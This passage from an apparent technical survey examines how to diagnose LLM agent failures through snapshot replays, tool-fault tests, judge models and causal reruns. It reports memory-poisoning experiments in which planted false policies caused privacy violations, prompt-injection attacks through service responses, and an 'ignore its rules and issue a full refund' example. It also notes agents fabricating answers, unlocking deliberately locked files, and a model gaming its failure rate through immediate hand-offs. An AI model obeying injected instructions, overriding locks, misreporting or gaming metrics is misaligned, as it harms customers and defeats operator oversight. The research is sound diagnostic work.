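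An investigator can use a series of snapshots to find when the fault began. With 30 daily snapshots, this takes about five tests if the investigator starts with the middle one and keeps halving the range, provided the fault persisted once it began. An old snapshot also lacks all the useful records written after it, so it helps to add the later records back in groups until the fault returns.

Ahad and colleagues wrote a program that reproduces the violation, then removes one record at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the chain up to three times after each removal. It found the false policy in 21 of the 24 attacks in which the violation recurred, and raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios without an attack. The team reached this result in its sixth round of tests, after changing the number of reruns and replacing one false policy, so the program may do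 worse on new cases. The program stops if it finds no violation at the start, so scenarios without one do not test whether it would wrongly attribute a fault in the model to memory.

In the three missed cases, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the false policy was gone. The researchers think it inferred them from clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs, which the harness had written back to the database. Deleting an original record may therefore not be enough. The survey of self-evolving agents by Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair whatever was derived from a deleted record. Deletion also lets the next-closest document into the prompt. Putting a neutral record in its place avoids this.

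When the researchers gave five models the false policies, violations rose by 51 to 69 points on average. The fault was therefore not specific to one model, although all five may rely too readily on retrieved policies.

An investigator should copy the finished memory store before swapping the model. Many systems also use a model to write memories, so without a fixed copy, the second model would be working from a different memory. In *StaleBench* (2026), the retrieved text contradicted itself 65.3% of the time when a smaller model updated the records and 2.7% of the time when a larger one did.

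### Why a suspicious record may not be the cause

One of the 70 false policies had no effect. The agents retrieved it for all three queries, and the account number it required appeared in their outputs, but gpt-oss-20b included the account number just as often when the policy was absent. Someone reading the log would have seen a false policy followed by the violation it prescribed. Deleting the policy would still have been worthwhile, but the violations would have continued.

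Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that counting suspicious items over many runs can also mislead. They analysed simulated attacks on agents, in which harmful instructions arrived either in responses from online services or in local files. Service responses carried the instructions in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack succeeded, but they also carried them in 84.6% of all the tasks. After adjustment for the type of task and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 (1 would mean no difference), with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either route was more dangerous. Similarly, if a record appears in 85% of an agent's failed runs, an investigator needs to know how often it appears in the successful ones.

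A second experiment tested whether a restored snapshot behaves like the original. It used 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored runs differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. The final results matched throughout, but the experiment cannot show whether a real model would have reacted differently to the changed tool failures.

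On this basis they propose a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history:

- Save a state from which the agent can continue, including its environment and any random numbers.
- Continue from it with the history unchanged, and report how closely the restored runs match the original.
- Continue from the same state with the suspected item removed, replaced or attributed to a different source, and repeat the runs unless they are exactly reproducible.
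- Use a method that only estimates the cause if it has proved accurate on representative cases where such experiments established the answer.

With a commercial model, exact reproduction may be impossible. In a small check, the researchers sent identical requests with the same random seed, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. An investigator would then have to compare how often the behaviour occurs under each condition, which takes many runs. The researchers estimate that 288 saved states with three runs per condition could detect a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points.

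That is too much work for most incidents, and neither of their own experiments applies the standard. A smaller test is enough for a team that can delete a doubtful record without losing anything useful. The standard is more useful for published claims about why agents fail and for expensive decisions such as retraining. It can also mislead if a bad record has already led the agent to damage a database, because correcting only the history leaves the damage in place and can make the record look harmless.

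### When memory and model are both necessary

Suppose the shop's memory contains the outdated note about a 14-day return window, while its system prompt gives the current 30 days. The old model followed the prompt when the two conflicted, but a new version follows the note. The shop tests each combination on a separate sample of 200 tasks:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 89% | 90% |
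| New model | 70% | 90% |

With the note, the new model drops 20 points and the old model drops only 1. The 19-point difference is an interaction between the note and the model version, and with a z-score of about 3.8 it is unlikely to be chance. The large drop requires both the note and the new model, so an engineer who ran only one test would find only one cause. They would blame memory if they only removed the note, or the new version if they only gave the old model the same memory.

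Something similar may have happened in the study by Ahad and colleagues, who tried stripping the instructions out of the false health-care policies before the agents read them. Violations continued in all 8 cases with gpt-oss-20b and in 7 of 8 with Mistral-7B, but in none of 7 with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers believe the first two models were picking up identifiers from old outputs in memory. If so, both the memory and the choice of model mattered. A run with empty memory could test that explanation.

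The shop can fix these refunds by deleting the note, which is much easier than replacing the model. But the new model may follow other outdated notes, so the shop should also search the agent's memory for records that contradict the current rules.

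## Two customer-facing agents: broken tools, changed instructions and model errors

A company whose agent serves customers all day needs a routine way to find the faulty layer. Two companies have described the methods they use for their own agents. Lumivate, which makes an agent that takes food and drink orders, tests the agent's parts separately before every code change. Meituan, which runs a food-delivery service, diagnoses individual failures after they happen.

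### Testing the parts without the model

Much of an agent is ordinary code that gives the same output for the same input. In Lumivate's agent, this code matches the customer's words to menu items, applies the rules for escalating a request and recalculates the price of an order. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes 238 tests in 23 groups. Of these, 225 each check one part of the code, and the other 13 are older tests that cover the whole agent and run separately. A typical single-part test supplies an order and a price list, then checks the total to the cent. The 225 single-part tests take 2.39 seconds altogether because they don't run a language model, while a live conversation takes a median of 73 seconds.

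A locked baseline stores the share of tests passed in each group. Whenever an engineer proposes a change, the suite runs again, and a drop in any group blocks the change. Four groups contain no tests, one for choosing tools and three for recalling stored information. The suite reports them as uncovered so that nobody mistakes them for groups with perfect scores.

To find out whether the groups can locate a fault, Zhang and colleagues replaced one part at a time with a broken version, such as one that never escalates anything:

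| Part they broke | Drop in overall pass rate (points) | Drop in that part's own group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting off-topic requests | 1.7 | 36.4 |
| Detecting signs of the customer's intent | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| Escalation | 4.6 | 50.0 |
| Scanning and blocking input | 5.0 | 63.2 |
| Rewording requests | 5.9 | 80.0 |
| Splitting a request into smaller goals | 5.9 | 90.9 |
| Matching words to menu items | 26.5 | 95.2 |

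The researchers acknowledge that a group written to test one part will almost inevitably fail when someone breaks that part. It is more informative that the other groups mostly kept passing. The broken part's own group fell furthest in five of the seven experiments and second furthest in the other two. Breaking the menu matching affected nine groups because other parts depend on it.

The researchers argue that someone watching only the overall score could dismiss the smaller drops as noise. That is true of scores from live conversations, but this suite has no noise. The off-topic fault made 4 of the 238 tests fail, all in one group, so an engineer who read the list of failed tests would have found it.

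An early version of the experiment produced a false pattern, in which the same unrelated groups failed whatever the researchers broke. They noticed the mistake when they ran the suite twice without any fault and the scores still changed. Orders from one run had stayed in the program's state and interfered with the next. The researchers fixed this by starting each run with a fresh copy of the program.

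They also repeated the experiment with Starbucks Singapore's menu and 16 new tests. Breaking a part lowered the score on its group of tests by 50 to 100 points. The overall score fell by 6 to 38 points. In most cases this was far more than in the first experiment, because each group made up a larger share of this small suite.

### What tests without a model cannot detect

The baseline records what the code does now, whether or not that behaviour is correct. If the code was already charging the wrong price when someone locked the baseline, the test will keep passing as long as the price stays wrong.

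Real faults were also harder to catch than planted ones. The researchers recreated two faults from the project's history, and neither made any test fail. In a more serious incident, engineers had tightened the rule that the agent must not place an order until the customer says "confirm". For a time afterwards, the agent failed to place the order in about half of the rounds, even though the customer had confirmed. An automated judge of live conversations barely registered the fault, and the company found it only through exhaustive human review.

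This behaviour belongs to the test group for choosing tools, which had no tests. Zhang and colleagues believe that adding one would block the fault in future. It would if the fault was in the code, but a test that never runs the model would still pass if new instructions had made the model less likely to call the ordering tool.

The suite also contacts no outside services, so it cannot reveal that a supplier has changed one of them.

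### When the agent reports that nothing was found

Suppose the shop's refund agent looks up a customer's orders through a search service. The service has always returned them in a field called "items", but an update renames the field to "results". The harness looks for "items", finds no such field and passes an empty list to the model. The agent tells the customer that it found no orders.

No error appears, because the service reports success. If the shop tests its harness with a stored response from last month, the test passes because that response still contains "items". An investigator who sees only the model's input cannot tell whether this fault occurred or the customer has never ordered anything. The service's raw response would show which is true, if the shop logged it.

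The investigator can also replay the run with a known good response in place of the one that came back, leaving everything else the same. Four faults that look alike to the customer then separate:

| Fault | What the trace contains | Result with a known good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | An explicit refusal from the service, such as error 403 | The agent finds the order |
| Changed format | A successful response with the orders under "results", then an empty list in the model's input | The agent finds the order |
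| Wrong data | A successful response in the usual format that disagrees with the shop's database | The agent finds the order |
| Correct data misread | The right order in the model's input, and an answer that contradicts it | The agent still fails |

The replay shows whether the fault lies in the tool or in what the agent does with a good response. It does not show which of the three tool faults occurred. To find that out, the investigator needs the trace and, for wrong data, also a record from outside the agent. The substitute should be as long and complicated as the real response. If the service returns 200 orders and the substitute contains one, a model that gets lost in long lists will succeed, and the investigator will wrongly blame the tool.

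The investigator has to replay the run more than once with the original response and more than once with the substitute, because the outcome can vary even when nothing is changed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) describe a program that works in the opposite direction. It records a run in which every tool works, then replays it with one tool response replaced by a faulty one. They tested five agents on ten scenarios for each type of fault. On average, the agents handled 8.8 of the 10 missing permissions and all 10 changed formats, but only 4.6 of the 10 wrong answers from tools. They did worst when an empty response meant that data was missing, passing 4.2 of 10 scenarios. When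 they failed these, they tended to treat the missing data as a negative result.

The renamed field could count as a changed format or as an empty response, depending on what reaches the model. The raw response shows that the format has changed, and the agents always coped with that fault. But if the harness turns the response into an empty list, the model receives the kind of fault the agents handled worst. Each fault had ten scenarios, some of them written by the researchers, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the gap.

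### Should the model have noticed?

The tool is at fault for the empty list even if a good model would have questioned it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents with the same tool faults. Llama-3.1-8B still reached the right answer in 18.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6%. If recovery decided where the fault lay, the same broken tool would often count as sound with DeepSeek and faulty with Llama.

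Recovery also depends on how the fault appears to the agent and what the harness lets the agent do. The agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 16.0% when it refused access at the same point in the same tasks. When the harness let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's success rate on locked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. An operator who had locked the files deliberately would not want an agent to unlock them.

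Kraishan measured separately how often the agents noticed a fault and how often they recovered from it. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. Yet after a wrong value they reached their usual end state 60.4% of the time, almost as often as without a fault. The recovery measure counts only changes to the environment, so an agent could count as having recovered even if it told the customer a wrong figure. A tool can therefore be broken even when the recovery rate is high.

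In the renamed-field example, the tool caused the failure, because the tool changed while the model did not, and restoring the old format restores the behaviour. The model also too readily accepts an empty list as correct. This second weakness may be worth fixing, but changing the agent fixes only some faults. When Mazumder and Lia made their weakest agent retry failed calls, it went from passing 3 of 10 timeout scenarios to passing all 10. With outdated data, it still passed only 3 or 4 out of 10, whatever they added.

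### Replaying a failure with one part changed

Meituan trains its customer-service model on the model's own mistakes. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which covers after-sales conversations in seven regions. The company has a strong reason to separate tool faults from model errors, because if it labelled a tool fault as a model error, the next version might learn to work around a broken tool.

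An AI model from another developer first screens the conversations and analyses the suspicious ones. Each analysis is then challenged in a separate review. The prompts omit which version answered and any earlier quality scores, so the conversation is the only basis for judgement. Only confirmed failures are investigated for a cause.

For each one, the system assembles an evidence package, which contains:

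- the complete conversation and the results of the tools that ran
- the written procedures, prompt and tool definitions that the model received, with their recent changes
- how well the training data covered similar situations
- the version of the judge that reported the failure

A recent change in the package may not be the cause, so where feasible the system replays the case and separately varies the model, the instructions, and the tool or harness contract (the format for exchanging data). Suppose the refund agent finds the order in 5% of replays after the field was renamed. If using another model raises that to 10%, restoring the older instructions leaves it at 5%, and restoring the old data format raises it to 95%, the contract change is the cause.

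Each verdict determines what happens next. Model errors become training examples, wrong instructions go to the people who write them, and tool or harness faults go to engineers. If the judge was wrong, the company discards the label. When the first defect in a conversation is a tool fault, the whole case goes to the engineers even if the model made mistakes later, because those later decisions started from a corrupted state. This is a cautious way to choose training data, but it doesn't establish the cause, since the early tool fault may have been harmless and a later model error may have ruined the conversation.

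### A case with two suspects

The choice can be hard, as one conversation in the report shows. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order that was never confirmed, and named the merchant. The context resolver, a tool that works out which order a conversation is about, returned an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier. The agent reported on that order. The customer corrected the agent, but the resolver returned the same order again and the agent's confirmation card still showed it. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human, and the agent never checked the right order.

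The resolver had supplied the wrong order, but the model also had the merchant's name from the customer and instructions not to reuse an earlier order's result after a correction. In the renamed-field example, the model had no such information.

The review confirmed the failure, but Jiang and colleagues do not report which cause the system finally chose. Two replays would help identify the cause. In the first, the resolver returns nothing, as it did earlier in this conversation, when the agent correctly asked the customer to pick the order. In the second, the resolver returns the wrong order again but a different model answers. If both replays avoid the error, either change would have prevented it, and "several causes" is the accurate verdict. Retraining only the model would leave the resolver supplying wrong orders, and the model may trust the next wrong order it receives if only the resolver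 is repaired.

### Why "unknown" is a useful verdict

Sometimes a replay cannot isolate the cause, perhaps because nobody logged the raw response or the failure doesn't recur. Meituan's system can then keep the label "unknown", and it holds the case back from training.

A forced choice would also distort the statistics. Suppose engineers replay 100 failures and trace 40 to the model and 20 to a tool, but can't determine the cause of the other 40. If the company assigns the unresolved cases to the model by default, it will report that the model causes 80% of failures, when the evidence shows only that the figure is between 40% and 80%. Training the model on the unresolved cases could also do harm. For example, a model that learned to treat every empty list as suspect would keep doing so for customers who really have no orders, even after the engineers had repaired the search.

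However, "unknown" can become a convenient label for difficult cases. Jiang and colleagues do not publish the share of failures given this label, which would help readers judge whether that happened. Nor do they report how often replay was feasible or how often it isolated a cause. Before a case becomes training data, a separate verification step must agree that the error was the model's own. But they say they have not reported how accurate the attribution is, and its errors pass into training. AI models carry out both the analysis and the review, so the two may also share blind spots.

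### What the deployment results support

After five rounds of training, the in-house model's rate of confirmed failures on a fixed set of 559 simulated conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97% (from about 36 to 11). A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4, the model Meituan wanted to replace, had a rate of 4.60%. The in-house model still completed slightly fewer simulated cases correctly than GPT-5.4, 94.1% compared with 96.8%.

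The failure rate can be misleading without the completion rate. With a different training method, the model learned to hand customers to a human in its first reply. Its failure rate was only 1.88% because it did almost nothing that could go wrong, but it completed only 15.1% of cases.

Among real users, satisfaction with the in-house model was 4.6 points lower than with GPT-5.4 at the start and 1.7 points higher in the last period. The final difference is not significant (p = 0.47, which implies a 95% interval from about 3 points lower to 6 points higher). "Parity" is therefore a reasonable description, but the in-house model could still be slightly worse.

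These results suggest that the process as a whole improved the service, but they don't show that the diagnoses were right. Engineers were repairing the harness during the same months, so we can't credit the model with all of the improvement between versions. The experiments also compared different ways of learning from the same selected failures, and none trained a model on failures that nobody had sorted by cause. Meituan could use Lumivate's method to test the diagnoses directly, by planting known faults in the tools, in the instructions and in both at once, then counting how often the replays led to the right diagnosis. Meituan would learn more about its own service this way than from a general benchmark of diagnosis from traces.

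## Can a reader of the log, or the agent itself, name the cause

Meituan's system reads a conversation before it replays anything. If reading were enough to find the cause, an investigator would save a lot of work. A language model could read the trace of each failed run and name the cause, or the agent could explain its own behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested an easier version of the first idea, in which a model, called the judge, looks for the step where a run went wrong.

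### Which agent, and at which step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. A judge's agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it identifies the right agent, and its step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step.

The benchmark came with three ways for a judge to look for the mistake in a log. The judge can read the whole log at once. It can read one step at a time and decide whether each is the mistake, but then it has to decide before it sees the consequences. It can also repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. A 29-step log takes about five of these choices, so a judge that got each one right 80% of the time would find the step only 33% of the time.

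At first, even the best models did badly. *AgenTracer* put the accuracy of leading reasoning models at generally below 10%. Newer models do better, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* found on two sets of Who&When logs, which average 9 and 29 steps:

| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
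| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Step accuracy is lower partly because one agent may act many times in a run, and long logs offer more wrong steps to choose from. The percentages imply a sample of only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8's 39% is 11 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 59%. The ranking of the three models on long logs could easily be due to chance.

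The benchmark may count some reasonable answers as errors, because it accepts only one answer for each failure. If the refund agent retrieves an outdated policy at step 3 and ignores the current one at step 5, two careful people could disagree about which step was decisive.

A judge can also find the right step without recognising what went wrong there. In *DeFA* (2026), two models each read 100 runs that involved images or video. Both named the exact step in 68% of runs and came within three steps of it in 88 or 89%, but they identified the type of error in only 40 and 42%. An investigator deciding what to repair needs to know the type of error more than the step.

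### Errors planted on purpose

Those 100 runs came from *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to *Who&When* with 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of a log. Attribution now looks almost solved for runs by a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left them out of its tests because it considered attribution on them nearly saturated.

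*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that high scores on such runs would carry over to real failures. It examined 311 of the benchmark's runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the step with the injected error was the last to contain any written reasoning. Always picking the last step with reasoning would therefore be right in 99.7% of runs, without reading the text, while GPT-4.1, which read the logs, was right in 58.8%.

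Xu and Gao trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored 99.7% or more. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points, but lowered the scores of models without such training by at most 9. A company that chose its diagnosis tool by benchmark score would therefore have picked a model that had learned the shortcut.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes 108 injected errors with 55 that agents made on their own. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%. The classifier did better on the injected errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The type of task may explain part of this, since every coding failure was injected and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks. On those other tasks alone, the classifier's gap between injected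 and natural errors was 12.5 points, down from 45.7 overall.

The judges also relied heavily on the agent's reasoning. Without it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the ALFAgent runs fell from 58.8% to about 15%. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because the injected mistake often appeared in the reasoning. But many commercial models hide their full reasoning, so someone reading a production log may also have to work without it.

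### Constraints and categories

AgentRx, a diagnosis method from 2026, gives the judge evidence that is easier to check. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes it as diagnosing critical errors using constraints drawn from logs and tool specifications. For the refund agent, one constraint could be that a refund never exceeds 100, and another that the agent verifies the customer's identity before it calls the refund tool. An engineer can check each violation in the trace. The first violation may still not be the cause, because an agent can skip the identity check and then fail only because the payment service is down.

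AgentRx also assigns each failure to a category, as does TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 annotated traces. Many of these categories fit more than one of the seven layers:

| Category | Source | Layers that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skips required steps or adds unnecessary ones | AgentRx | Capability, a contradictory prompt, an instruction lost from memory, a new version |
| The agent misreads a tool's output | AgentRx, TRAIL | Capability, a new version, or tool access if the output is misleading |
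| A guardrail or access rule blocks the agent | AgentRx | Safety policy, tool access |
| The agent forgets important context | TRAIL | Memory, capability |
| The answer has the wrong format | TRAIL | Capability, prompt, a new version, or measurement if the grader is too strict |

Better wording could remove some of the overlap, but the effects of a new version and of a long-standing weakness would still look the same in a single log.

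Finding the critical step is hard even with good categories. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* tested two judges on 29 retail conversations from the AgentRx benchmark and gave them the tool calls the agent should have made. GPT-5.5 scored 0.310 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.414. The test used AgentRx's categories and checklist but not its constraints, so it doesn't show how much the constraints would have helped.

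### Searching a long log

The main proposal in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* concerns much longer logs. A judge given hundreds of thousands of tokens tends to settle on the first plausible explanation and leave the rest of the log unread. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, therefore let the judge answer once and then prompted it three more times, in one of two ways. In one version, they asked it each time to reconsider its answer. In the other, which they call Continual Search, they asked it each time to challenge its answer by looking for evidence it had not yet examined.

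They tried this on four existing benchmarks and a new one, MegaRCA-Mix, which contains 50 failed runs with labels from human annotators. The judge could open the trace, the configuration, the system logs and the grader's output. These are the results for Opus 4.8:

| Benchmark | Median log length in tokens | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
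| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

Each benchmark has its own scoring rule, so only scores within a row are comparable. Searching helped on the long logs but not on the short ones, where the judge had probably read everything before its first answer. The results for GPT-5.5 were less clear. On MegaRCA-Mix, its score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 whether the researchers asked it to search or only to reconsider. On Who&When, asking it to search lowered its score from 0.516 to 0.437, or 10 fewer correct answers out of 126.

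Reading more of the log improved the score, but combining several answers did not. On TRAIL, a majority vote over four separate answers from Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, and a panel of four different models scored 0.431, both below the single first answer. The vote also cost nearly twice as much as Continual Search. Continual Search scored higher than reconsidering the answer in all four repetitions on TRAIL, by 0.021 to 0.064. Its gain on MegaRCA-Mix was larger but is less certain, because it comes from a single run on 50 cases.

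One MegaRCA-Mix case shows how a judge can wrongly blame the model. A user had asked an agent to schedule a "Film Production Day", email a friend about it and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. The agent waited for a reply, got none and stopped. The judge read the trace, saw that the wait had lasted about three seconds of real time, and concluded that the agent had given up too early. On its next turn, the judge opened the configuration file and the console log and found that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the environment had delivered nothing. It then changed its verdict to an environment fault.

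The instructions for MegaRCA-Mix place the fault outside the model if the environment is broken, the grader is wrong, a tool is bad or an instruction is missing, "even if the agent also stumbled". This rule corrects a tendency to blame the model, but it could lead to blaming a broken tool for a failure it did not cause. The instructions reduce this risk by tying every verdict to the first point where the run departed from what an ideal agent would have done.

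The researchers also counted how often Opus 4.8 recognised faults in the benchmark itself, such as a grader that contradicted the instructions. It found only 5% of them in its first answer and 50% after one more turn of searching, and the share stayed at 50% after that. It never reported such a fault where there was none. A reported fault is therefore strong evidence that the test is faulty, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that it is sound. If the prior probability of a measurement fault is 0.10, the absence of a report lowers it to about 0.095 after the first answer and about 0.05 after the search.

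The same instructions forbid the judge from looking at other attempts at the same task. This keeps each verdict separate, but it also means the judge cannot tell whether the agent used to succeed.

### Information the judge does not express

A judge that gives a wrong verdict may still have picked up the evidence. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* examined the internal activations of seven small open models as they read the Who&When logs. It trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations at the end of each step to estimate whether that step was the mistake. With Qwen 7B on the short logs, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The probe did better than the best prompt for all seven models, on both short and long logs.

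The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But the probe can't show that the models know the answer and withhold it, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted models had none. It may have learned what a faulty step usually looks like, as the classifiers in Xu and Gao's audit did. There, a probe on another Qwen model was right on 77.8% of AFTraj's injected errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones.

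A second experiment is more convincing. Transformer models contain attention heads, components that determine which parts of the input influence the next word. The experiment used labelled examples to find heads that tended to focus on the faulty step, and separately found heads that had a strong effect on the model's answer. On new logs, the second group of heads were adjusted to steer the answer towards the step that most of the first group focused on. This identified the faulty step more often than the best prompt did in all 14 combinations of model and log type. Some attention heads had therefore focused on faulty steps that the models' answers did not mention.

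The corrected models still found at most 38% of the steps, fewer than the best commercial models find by answering normally. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an investigator cannot use it with a commercial judge.

### Asking the agent

Asking the agent to explain itself takes almost no effort, but the agent often lacks the information needed to answer. The tool robopsych, for example, sensibly asks a model to separate its own tendencies, outside constraints and effects of the conversation. In terms of the seven layers, the first group would cover capability and trained habits, the second the system prompt, filters and tools, and the third the memory within a session.

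If the harness has turned a renamed field into an empty list, the refund agent will truthfully report that the search found no orders. After Claude Code had deleted its earlier reasoning, it could only reconstruct its reasons for old edits. And if a filter had already moved a conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a user who asked Fable 5 why it had become worse would have received a guess from Opus 4.8.

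Trained habits are also hard to report because an agent has no direct view of its weights, so it may give the usual reason for a behaviour instead of the actual one. Zavattari and colleagues found agents that asked for clarification even though their internal activations represented the request as clear. Such an agent could easily explain its question by saying that the request was ambiguous.

If an agent does better after explaining its mistakes, that does not prove the explanation right. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model play Gomoku, a board game in which five stones in a row win, and write down lessons from its games. With the lessons in its prompt, the model chose a good move in 9.2 to 10.3% of 1,756 positions, up from 8.0%. The whole gain came from fewer illegal moves, such as playing on an occupied point. Among its legal moves, the share of good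 ones did not improve in any of 12 comparisons. Someone who saw only the overall score might have thought the agent understood why it was losing. This evidence is indirect, because the model wrote advice for future games and was not asked what caused a particular mistake.

Pressing the agent for a better explanation may also make its explanation worse. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to challenge its verdicts on short logs, it gave up correct ones, and an agent under repeated questioning could likewise give up a correct explanation.

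An operator can measure how informative an agent's self-reports are by planting faults. Suppose the shop removes the refund tool in half of its test runs and then asks the agent what went wrong. If the agent blames an outside constraint in 60% of the runs without the tool and 50% of the runs with it, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and such a report raises the probability of a tool fault only from 0.20 to 0.23. If the second figure is 5% instead of 50%, the ratio is 12 and the probability rises to 0.75.

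Without such a test, a self-report is a useful lead when it names something the investigator can look up or change, such as a line of the prompt, a stored record or an error message. The false policy that agents cited in the study by Ahad and colleagues was such a lead. A reply such as "I was being too cautious" gives the investigator nothing to check and should hardly affect the ranking of causes. The investigator should ask in the original session, because a new one lacks the context the agent would need to describe.

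### Human labels as the standard

People can agree closely when they sort failures by cause. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.929 between annotators on a software engineering benchmark. The best automatic judge, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute failures to the task when the agent had caused them. Opus 4.8's early mistakes on MegaRCA-Mix were the opposite, so an investigator cannot assume that all judges share one bias and correct for it.

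High agreement shows that people apply the categories in the same way, but they can all be wrong if the log lacks the decisive evidence. For example, two annotators who see an empty list of orders will agree that the customer had none, even if that is wrong. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent logs that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence, and the Scale AI researchers concede that labels for very large logs may contain errors. If 20% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 80%, and a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes can score higher.

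Annotators also follow different rules for assigning blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* counts a step as an error if the agent fails to handle a tool error and this contributes to the failure. The MegaRCA-Mix rule still blames the tool in that case. Suppose the payment service times out and the refund agent announces the refund anyway. A judge that blames the agent's message would be marked correct under the first rule but wrong under the MegaRCA-Mix rule, though the shop would want to fix both the service and the agent.

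Injected errors avoid these disputes, but they can leave traces like those Xu and Gao found. Labels from logs of natural failures are a good test of whether a judge reads as carefully as a person would, but a weaker test of whether it has found the cause. Someone can establish the cause only by running the agent again with the suspected part changed.

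## Can a rerun show which step caused the failure

Meituan replaces a whole part of the agent, such as its model or its instructions, and replays a failed conversation. An investigator can also change a single step and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source program that does this.

### Restarting from the middle

Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call pays out the money, but it only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

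To test a step, the program goes through four stages:

1. It restores everything the agent had in front of it before that step: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the messages so far.
2. It changes the step.
3. It lets the agent continue on its own, many times over.
4. It compares how often the runs end badly.

The program can make the change by asking the same model to decide again, forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing the earlier messages, or letting another model take over from that step.

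### Subtracting the lucky reruns

Suppose the shop's refund agent opens an outdated policy page at step 6 and later declines a valid refund. An investigator restores the state before step 6, makes the agent open the current page instead, and lets it continue. Of 20 such reruns, 15 succeed. Some of them might have succeeded anyway, so the investigator also restarts the agent 20 times from the same state with its original action, and 4 of these reruns succeed. The effect of the change is:

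success rate with the change − success rate of unchanged reruns = 75% − 20% = 55 percentage points

Without the unchanged reruns, the investigator would have credited the change with all 75 points. The standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 81 points. The change almost certainly helped, but 20 runs of each kind are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

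Subtracting the success rate of unchanged reruns can reverse which task appears to benefit more from repairs. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) repaired small errors in failed runs by teams of agents and compared the results with unchanged reruns from the same points. After the repairs, one system solved 49.4% of the school maths problems and 42.0% of the general-knowledge questions it had failed. Unchanged reruns solved 42.1% of the maths problems but only 1.0% of the questions. The repairs therefore added 41 percentage points on the questions and 7.3 on the maths problems, and the confidence interval for the maths gain includes zero.

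*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems. When the researchers reran the tasks from scratch, with up to three attempts, 6.9% of the failures became successes. Chance also turned successes into failures. When they reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

A rerun can succeed by luck without fixing what caused the original failure. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the original run failed because the web pages they retrieved did not contain the data. The rerun didn't find the data either. Its agents answered 30%, admitting that they were relying on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

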